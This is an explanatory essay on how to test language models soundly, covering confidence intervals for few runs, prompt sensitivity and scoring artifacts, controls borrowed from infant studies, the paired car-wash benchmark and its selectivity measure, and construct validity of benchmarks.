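An exact 95 per cent interval gives the values of p that are reasonably compatible with a result. At the lower limit, a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of 2.5 per cent. At the upper limit, a result at least as bad has that probability. For one correct answer in one run, the lower limit is 2.5 per cent, because the probability of that result is p. The upper limit is 100 per cent, because a perfect model would have produced the same result. For no correct answers in ten runs, the upper limit comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 31 per cent.

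| Correct answers | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

A single correct answer therefore rules out almost nothing. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors hides this, because for one correct answer in one run it gives exactly 100 per cent with no uncertainty. A 2025 paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, cited in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

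Comparing two models on one run each is no better. If one model is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, half of these comparisons will end in a tie. In another 15 per cent, the weaker model will be right and the stronger one wrong.

Jo's 20 runs per prompt were enough to show that STAR beat the facts about the user, with 17 correct answers against 6, but too few for the finer comparisons. Jo credits the facts with adding 10 percentage points to STAR and the background with adding another 5, but these gains are only two correct answers and one. Even the combined rise from 17 to 20 would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time if the prompts were equally good. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself less often after using STAR, and Jo offers an explanation for this. But only three STAR answers had needed correcting, and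 the model corrected two of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

Setting the temperature close to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models grade the same answers five times with identical prompts. With the temperature near zero, 89.8 per cent of the grades matched. They attribute the remaining mismatches to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.89 at this setting and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

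Newer models also vary between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models support medical claims with quotations, ran the same test three times. One of Claude Opus 5's scores was 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2 per cent, while another stayed between 98.0 and 99.1. A six-point difference between two models could therefore be mostly chance on the first measure, but on the second it would be much stronger evidence of a real difference.

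These intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of the same prompt. Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question correctly in 0 of 20 runs, which suggests a true rate of at most about 17 per cent. The same model scored 85 per cent with STAR, which more runs of the bare question could not have shown.

### Shallow cues or bad scoring

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's answers change with the wording. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial changes to a prompt's format could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, cite that result and argue that such inconsistency raises doubts about whether a model captures a question's meaning or relies on "superficial cues".

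In one study, researchers reworded factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and tested 13 models, mostly older ones. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed more than the averages showed. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9 per cent on a set of factual questions with the original wording. It scored the same when judged by its most common result on each question across all the wordings. Yet that result differed from the original one on 23 per cent of the questions, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others. GPT-4.1 was steadier, but its results still varied with the wording on 15 per cent of school mathematics problems. Some of this variation may come from faulty rewordings, because human checkers did not accept all of them as equivalent. Larger models and those using thinking mode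 were more consistent, but not fully.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many studies that use multiple-choice questions compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of reading its reply. A change of format can shift those probabilities even if the model would have written the right answer. Other studies search the reply for an exact phrase, a method with the same weakness as Jo's first scoring program.

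Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format around each question. When they scored Gemma-2 on a set of science questions by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a set of mathematics problems, an ordinary scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from the language model judge.

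*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also found that scoring by probability rewards particular phrasings. Giving the scorer several phrasings of the correct option, but only one of each wrong option, raised scores by 5 to 9 points without any change to the model.

A model used as a judge can be sensitive to wording too. Subasic and colleagues gave model judges five versions of their instructions, and the average agreement between versions was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for people given the same versions. This weakens the case for trusting a single judge prompt, but it doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' result, because they checked their judge against human graders and found close agreement.

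The human grades are the best evidence in the dispute, and they support both sides. Graders marked one model's answers to each question under all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as proof that templates matter little. But on the other 27 per cent, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and on the hardest science questions that share was 48 per cent. Accurate scoring makes a model's average look stable, as Faghih and colleagues also found, but individual answers still change, and those are usually all an informal tester has.

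More recent models show the same mixture. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
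| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so it might have done better in ordinary use. The team also ran each version only once and reported the worst result of each type, which makes the drops look larger if some of the variation is chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two problems they would deal with first. It reworded 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable change in the models' overall choices.

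The very large swings in older studies are therefore poor evidence of shallow processing unless the scoring was sound. The smaller changes that remain are real, and they show that something besides the meaning of the question affects some answers, but not that the model ignores the meaning. Rewording instructions also shifts people's judgements, though by less.

### What success and failure can prove

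Because GPT-3 was sensitive to prompts, its early users concluded that a failed prompt cannot show that the model lacks an ability, though a good prompt can show that it has one. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about using the model to write fiction, says that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

The rule holds because success and failure come about differently. A model can fail because the prompt looked like the start of a joke, the required format was awkward, or sampling picked a bad first word. None of these would help it prove a difficult theorem. In Jo's first experiment, for example, Sonnet 4.5 failed 20 times with the bare question, but that did not mean it was unable to work out that the car had to be there.

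An early dispute over GPT-3 shows how easily testers can overlook this. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3, to look for questions the model would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. The game had probably made the model look worse. But Marcus and Davis had selected these questions because the first answers were wrong, so the game would probably also have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt.

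The first half of the rule fails when the correct answer is easy to guess. The car-wash question has only two options, so a program guessing at random would answer at least one of five wordings correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The same problem affects a measure that Faghih and colleagues call latent capability, the share of questions a model gets right with at least one wording. In some cases it was about 30 percentage points above accuracy on the original wording. Their questions were harder to guess than a two-option question, but adding wordings can still only raise this measure.

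A prompt can also supply the reasoning it is meant to reveal. When Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. But the follow-up question pointed out the fact the model had missed. In one test of whether models had the knowledge to avoid a trap, Wu and colleagues told them outright what the trap was, and more than 90 per cent of the failures became correct refusals. Such results show that a model can use a fact it has just been given, but not that it could have found the fact itself.

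STAR gives away less, because it doesn't mention the car. Jo's result is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had the necessary knowledge and could apply it. But STAR did tell the model to state what it needed to accomplish, and the model never got the right answer in the 40 runs that included neither STAR nor the facts about the user. Nwadike and colleagues count choosing each step as part of reasoning, and by that definition the prompt supplied some of the reasoning. A prompt may also push a model towards one answer, raising its accuracy on trick questions without making it better at telling when the trick applies.

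Failures can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability if the prompts are varied enough. Suppose that one reasonable prompt in three would bring out the ability, and that the prompts succeed or fail independently. Ten prompts would then all fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Ten small variations on one sentence, or ten runs of one prompt, would not be independent. Failures on ten very different prompts are good evidence that an ordinary user is unlikely to find one that works, though some unusual prompt still might.

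## What a controlled experiment requires

A model that answers "drive" to ten wordings of the car-wash question will probably answer "drive" to an eleventh. The tester still doesn't know whether the model considered that the car has to be at the car wash, or whether it recommends driving regardless of the errand. More runs and wordings cannot separate these explanations, because both predict "drive" every time. The tester needs a question for which the two explanations predict different answers.

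Psychologists who study infants and animals often face this problem, because their subjects cannot say what they were thinking. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends testing language models with the methods of developmental psychology, and Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend methods from animal research. Melanie Mitchell sets out six such principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025. She considers one perhaps the most important: to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. She thinks AI researchers largely ignore this principle. Her examples include Clever Hans and a long dispute about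 infants.

### Helpers, hinderers and a bounce

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed a puppet scene to infants aged six and ten months. The climber, a wooden disc with eyes, tried and failed to get up a hill. Then either a helper pushed it to the top or a hinderer pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for the helper or the hinderer afterwards, most chose the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. To test the rival explanation that infants simply like upward movement, they had also replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then chose the two pushers equally often.

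Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, noticed another difference between the scenes. The climber bounced after the helper got it to the top, but never after the hinderer's push. Perhaps the infants just liked the bouncing. To test this, the team varied when the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
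|---|---|---|---|
| After the helper's push | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After the hinderer's push | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| After both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

In the 2007 scenes, the bounce came only after the helper's push, so both explanations predicted the same choice, and testing more infants could not have distinguished between them. When Scarf and colleagues changed which scenes included the bounce, the infants' choices changed accordingly.

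Twelve out of 16 is not strong evidence by itself. It is statistically significant (p = 0.038) only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the chance of an equally large preference in the other direction. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, because a gap as large as 12 against 4 would arise only about 1 per cent of the time if the timing of the bounce made no difference. The team also guarded against Clever Hans cues. Parents closed their eyes while the infant chose, and the experimenter holding the tray did not know which puppet was which.

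But the control had its own problems. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, pointed out that the climber in the new videos had loose pupils, so it looked downhill for much of the scene. It also moved at a steady speed instead of slowing down as if struggling. Infants might not have realised that it wanted to reach the top, and so had no reason to see anyone as helping. Hamlin showed 24 infants the original videos and another 24 the videos by Scarf's team. In every video, the climber bounced after the helper's push. In the original group, 20 infants chose the helper, compared with 9 in the other group. Both groups saw the bounce, so it could not explain the difference.

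*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest test so far, a replication across 37 laboratories that tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Infants chose the helper 49.34 per cent of the time, which is what chance would produce. Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026) did find a preference, but it used a scene with a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The question about infants is still open, partly because the early control changed the climber's eyes and speed as well as the bounce.

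A failure can also have more than one explanation. Jean Piaget thought that infants younger than about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers think these infants do know, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to get it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the same reasoning to models that can track grammar but do badly when asked about it.

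### Eight requirements

In a Twitter thread, Frank (2023) turned this approach into minimum standards. He compares one answer from a model to one measurement of one person. He writes that it would be very odd to ask a stranger in the street about graph colouring, a topic in computer science, and then announce what people can or cannot compute. He asks for at least dozens of questions and dozens of answers, several prompts, an argument that the task measures the intended ability, and a control condition.

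His example of a control concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a false-belief question, someone thinks an object is still where they left it, but it has since moved. In the matching control, a photograph shows the object in its old place. Both questions involve an outdated record of the world, but only the first involves a mind. A subject who fails both may therefore have trouble with outdated records rather than with minds.

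Very small changes to such questions can affect the result. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a false-belief test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it.

Frank's standards and the precautions in the infant studies suggest eight requirements for testing a model.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
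|---|---|
| State the rival explanations first | Asking only questions to which all of them predict the same answer |
| Use minimal pairs | Crediting one fact with an effect of length, topic or wording |
| Write new items | Mistaking a remembered answer for one the model worked out |
| Counterbalance the order of options | Mistaking a habit of picking option B for a judgement |
| Repeat the runs | Mistaking a lucky or unlucky answer for the usual one |
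| Fix the scoring rule in advance | Picking whichever rule gives the hoped-for result |
| Score blind | Reading the expected answer into the reply |
| Test people under equal conditions | Treating an ordinary human mistake as a special defect of machines |

*The Model Says Walk*, by Yubo Li and colleagues, applies most of these to the car-wash question and many others like it.

### A couch and a lamp

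Each of Li's scenarios offers two actions. An obvious cue, such as a short distance, favours one of them (walking). An unstated condition, such as the car having to be at the car wash, can rule out that action and leave the other (driving), which the researchers call the constraint-heavy action. The condition applies in the Active version of a scenario. In the Removed version, one fact is changed so that the condition no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. In another pair, the only edit replaces a couch, which is far too heavy to carry, with a lamp light enough to carry.

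Let pA be the probability that the model chooses the constraint-heavy action in the Active version, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is then

S = pA − pR

A model that always drives has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S is 0. A model that always walks also scores 0. Only a model that drives when it needs the car and walks when it doesn't can score 1. (Unlike d′, S can change when a model merely becomes readier to drive.)

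The same information can also be expressed as balanced accuracy:

[pA + (1 − pR)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Most tests of hidden conditions use only Active questions, so they report pA. Subtracting the balanced accuracy shows how much this flatters a model:

pA − (1 + S) / 2 = [pR − (1 − pA)] / 2

Here pR is how often the model applies the condition when it is absent, and 1 − pA is how often it misses the condition when it is present. Accuracy on Active questions therefore overstates a model's ability exactly when the first rate is higher than the second.

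Suppose one model chooses driving in 95 per cent of Active questions and 45 per cent of Removed ones. Its S is 0.50 and its balanced accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.20 lower than its Active score. A second model chooses driving in 80 per cent of Active questions and 10 per cent of Removed ones, so its S is 0.70 and its balanced accuracy is 0.85. An Active-only test would rank the first model higher, although its decisions depend less on whether the car is needed.

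Jo's experiments with STAR had no Removed version, so they cannot show whether Claude would also have recommended driving to buy a gift card.

### The distance sweeps

Li and colleagues began with seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They put a question to the model, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word. The score is

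s = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. With coffee, it makes sense to walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance.

The two explanations predict different curves. If the need for the car alone determines the answer, the car-wash score should be below zero at every distance. If it is one of several considerations, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower. All seven models showed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. Six models switched from walking to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

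The need for the car did affect these models' answers. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, scored 26.7 for coffee and 12.8 for the car wash. These scores are logarithms of the odds of walking, so needing the car cut those odds about a millionfold. But the model favoured walking short distances so strongly that walking was still by far the more likely answer.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the only one to favour driving at all 14 distances. But even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it preferred walking only slightly, with a score of 0.9, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. On a wider set of questions in which something has to be at the destination, it was right only 31.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that an informal tester would have been wrong to credit it with noticing that the car had to be there.

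The sweeps have two weaknesses. First, a high correlation shows that the curves fall together, but the gap between them can still vary. For Qwen3-8B the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9, so the paper's description of it as "roughly constant" is generous. Second, the models had to answer without writing any reasoning first, so the curves show only their initial inclination, which might change in thinking mode.

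Replacing the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop gave similar curves. But when the cue was the low price of a shop that could not provide the service, five of six models made the right choice at every price. The researchers also ran a sweep in which a nearby business sounded more and more suitable for repairing a tyre. They drew no conclusion from it because the business at the end of the scale, a petrol station with a car care centre, might well repair tyres.

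### Five hundred questions with loose pairs

To see how common the failure is, the researchers wrote 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and gave each one to 14 models ten times. The 142 main Active questions cover five kinds of condition, including presence (an object may have to be at the destination), capability (the chosen means may be unable to do the job), and scope (a shop may not offer the service).

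On average, the models answered 84.2 per cent of the Active questions correctly, but only 61.5 per cent of those about presence, the kind that includes the car-wash question. Their averages for the other kinds ranged from 81.7 to 93.3 per cent. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 29.4 per cent on presence. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the cue, average accuracy rose from 70.0 per cent with the strongest cue to 84.3 per cent with the weakest. A car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, for instance, is a stronger cue than one two miles away.

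HOB also has 141 Removed questions, on which 11 of the 14 models did worse than on the Active ones. This is only weak evidence that some of the correct Active answers came from a general preference for the constraint-heavy action, because the pairs differ in too many ways. In one Active question, someone needs a clean car before a road trip tomorrow, while in its Removed version, someone needs a gift card for a friend's birthday. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the car, the trip, the deadline or the birthday. The two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs met the similarity standard that the researchers adopted for their next set.

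### A hundred validated pairs

That set, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each with tightly matched versions. The Active and Removed versions differ in length by at most two words, and the question and the two options stay the same.

Each scenario also has two longer versions. One states the missing fact ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and the other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length ("the couch has a light gray fabric cover"). The irrelevant clause helps a tester tell whether a model used the fact about weight or just paid more attention to the couch because there was more text about it. That clause had almost no effect. Compared with it, stating the missing fact raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. These models could use the fact when it was given, so some of their errors came from failing to supply it themselves.

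Five human raters determined the right answers by judging every version of each of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five preferred the same action and the edit reversed that preference. Two auditors also had to agree that the edit had changed nothing else.

This removed questions that would have penalised a model for answering correctly. One depended on a jewellery shop being unable to replace a watch battery, but many can. Another depended on household bleach being no use in a swimming pool, although people can chlorinate a pool with it. An informal tester who writes a trick question alone has nobody to point out such mistakes.

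The researchers preregistered their analysis on 10 July 2026, recording which comparisons they would make and how. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch of scenarios before collecting any answers to it, so that a later edit would show. The plan originally required each scenario to have an average naturalness rating of at least 4 out of 5, but this would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. The researchers lowered the limit to 3 after looking at the ratings but before looking at any model's answers, and they logged the change so that readers can judge it.

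Ten models answered each version seven times, giving about 28,000 answers. Each answer had to begin with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and a program read the letter. The constraint-heavy action was option A in 43 scenarios and option B in 57, and the order was meant to be the same in both versions of a scenario. A model that always picked B would score 57 per cent on the Active questions alone, but its S would be 0.

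CORE-100 uses new scenarios, but the viral car-wash question may have been in the models' training data. Pairing gives some protection, because a model that had merely learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up would also answer "drive" in the Removed version. Another way to reduce reliance on memory is to change the rules of a familiar puzzle. Mitchell describes how she and Martha Lewis gave GPT models and people letter puzzles, such as "abc changes to abd, so what does pqrs change to?", with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did substantially worse.

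### What the pairs revealed

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so accuracy on Active questions alone overstated how well every model did. The table lists the results in order of selectivity.

| | pA | pR | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
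| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every Active question right but came fourth on paired scoring. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions. GPT-5.4 chose that action in 31 per cent of its Removed answers, which lowered its S to 0.61.

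The exact ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that the Active score overstated each model's performance. The 95 per cent intervals for S overlap, at 0.74 to 0.89 for fourth-placed Claude and 0.78 to 0.90 for second-placed DeepSeek R1. The researchers tested for overstatement in each model, but not whether Claude was really worse than DeepSeek R1.

These intervals treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Claude answered each question seven times but gave nearly the same answers every time, so 700 answers to the Removed questions contain little more information than 100. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 scenarios at random from the set, with replacement, and recalculated S each time. If they had treated all 700 answers as independent, Claude's interval would have been about 0.79 to 0.85, which is much too narrow. Lin lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication,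 as a common failure in research on language models. Measuring how well a model does on a kind of question requires more questions of that kind, because repeated runs only show how stable the model is on a single question.

The errors in the Removed versions are also less serious than those in the Active ones. Someone who drives to collect a lamp wastes some petrol but still gets the lamp, whereas someone who walks to collect a couch has to go home without it. S counts both errors equally, which is reasonable for measuring whether a decision depends on the object's weight, but a user might sensibly prefer a model that is too cautious. The human raters also over-applied conditions more often than they missed them. Their Active score overstates their performance by 0.03, close to the 0.04 for DeepSeek R1.

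When models missed a condition, it was usually presence. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 answered 47 per cent of Active presence questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these questions right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96 per cent, so the paper's conclusion that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is too sweeping. There were only 16 presence scenarios, though, so a perfect score doesn't rule out failures on others.

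### Prompts that looked like fixes

To see whether a prompt makes a model more selective or only more cautious, the researchers tested three added instructions on both versions of each scenario. They told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Testing each instruction on four models gave 12 comparisons.

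If no instruction had any effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 about 46 per cent of the time. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Only one result remained significant after correction, a gain of 0.041 in S when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Its p-value rose from 0.0032 to 0.038. The same instruction appeared to lower the S of GPT-OSS-120B by 0.056, but that result's p-value, the next smallest, rose from 0.0102 to 0.112.

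A fourth instruction, which the researchers kept out of the main analysis, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's Active score fell by only 0.003. But the model chose the constraint-heavy action in many more Removed questions, and its S fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A tester with only Active questions would have concluded that the instruction was harmless.

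With the instruction to list conditions, the share of all 500 HOB prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in every run rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. But on the Active questions, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. A large improvement on the Removed questions hid this drop in the overall result.

A simple shift towards caution would not explain GPT-5.4's results on HOB, where its share rose by 10.6 points on the Active questions and 12.1 points on the Removed ones. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its S by 0.044. According to the paper's summary, prompting fixes "largely vanish under paired scoring", but GPT-5.4's results on the two benchmarks conflict even when both kinds of question count. The benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify which difference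 is responsible.

### A judge with the wrong notes

For HOB, another language model graded the free-form answers and was given the hidden condition. To find out how much this extra information affects grading, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers twice. The program had already read the correct letter from each of these answers. In one round, GPT-5.4 received only the question, the right answer and the reply, and it agreed with the program on all 480.

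In the other round, it also received notes on the condition from the Active version, even when grading a Removed answer. It still graded all 360 answers to the other versions correctly. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers as wrong, along with all 24 incorrect ones, so it passed only one of the 120. Anyone relying on these grades would have concluded that the models applied the condition 99 per cent of the time when it was absent, although the true figure in this sample was 20 per cent.

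This is why a scorer should know as little as possible about what the tester expects. A person who marks answers about the lamp while thinking about the couch could make the same mistake. Fixed options that a program can read avoid the problem. If the answers must be free text, each version needs its own marking instructions, and the scorer should not know which model wrote the answer.

### People and models under different conditions

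Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters' S of 0.867, and by less than 0.01. But the raters had an advantage, because their ratings also determined which scenarios stayed in the set. A scenario stayed only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so the raters' pA had to be at least 0.8 and their pR at most 0.2, which guaranteed them an S of at least 0.6. The models had no such guarantee, because their answers did not affect which scenarios were kept.

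The same pool of raters also took part in all three rounds, so some of them saw revised versions of scenarios they had already judged. Their S was 0.801 on the 54 scenarios from the first round, but above 0.93 on those from the later rounds. The comparison would be fairer if new people answered the finished set.

Those people would also need the same options as the models. The raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to choose A or B. Forced choice makes scoring reliable, but it may hide a sensible reply such as asking how big the lamp is. It also excludes much of what makes ordinary advice useful, such as a warning to measure the car before setting off.

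Li and colleagues make claims only about the models' behaviour, not about what happened inside them. They describe a model as right for the wrong reason if it gave the right answer in the Active version and kept to the same action in the Removed version. Their scenarios are all in English, and the models are the versions available in July 2026. Claude drafted the texts, which could have favoured the two Claude models in the study, although neither ranked first.

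## What a controlled result supports, and a test a practitioner can run

In the paired test from *The Model Says Walk*, the best models usually changed their choice when one decisive fact changed. Anyone who concludes from this that the models reason is also predicting that they will do well with contracts, timetables and proofs, which the test did not include.

More tests with couches and lamps cannot confirm the prediction, though it may be right. Models have passed one test of a concept and failed another. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme and then rhymed "out" with "soft". The evidence needed to justify the wider claim depends on what makes a test valid, and philosophers of psychology have three main answers to that question.

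### Three accounts of validity

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of predicted relations. For example, people who score well on a reasoning test should also do well on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a short time, but their scores should have little to do with their emotional intelligence. On this account, a reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit the predicted pattern.

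Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, instead treated validity as the strength of the argument for a particular interpretation of a test score. A firm that uses a reasoning score to choose a model for sorting customer complaints would have to argue that the model would score similarly on other questions, that the score predicts good sorting, and that the likely mistakes are tolerable. The same score might justify one use but not another.

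Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave the strictest account of test validity in 2004. They hold that a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores, as heat causes the liquid in a thermometer to rise.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares the three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and prefers nomological networks for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow abilities such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning, so on Borsboom's account nobody could yet call a reasoning benchmark valid. Messick and Kane's account avoids this problem, but an argument about how to use a score does not explain what reasoning is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben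 adds that networks are easier to test on models than on people, because the same model can take any number of tests.

Freiesleben suggests starting with a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities and consists of narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. If it doesn't, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the data alone. He would often suspect the benchmarks first.

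Borsboom objects to this approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that any real causal structure would produce correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. He also thinks a good fit partly justifies using the word "reasoning" even without such a structure.

Borsboom's objection is stronger for models than for people, because a larger model with more training data usually does better at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate, whether or not they require the same ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns found that the capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size. The network therefore gets a serious test only when it predicts a pattern that general improvement would not, such as two reasoning tests correlating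 more strongly with each other than with a vocabulary test.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. For language models the share can be much higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

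This single factor may not reflect general intelligence. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which inflates the share of variation the factor explains. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 per cent among four models from the period when developers began training models to reason at length. The newer models may be more specialised, but with only four models, one factor would typically explain more than half of the variation even if the scores were random.

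Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Two of the tasks measure working memory in people. Digit span involves repeating a list of digits forwards or backwards, and n-back involves deciding whether the current letter matches the one two or three places earlier. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.317 among 345 people but only 0.076 among the models. Grouping all 13 tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure reduced the error in predicting new model families' scores by only 3 per cent, and 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well.

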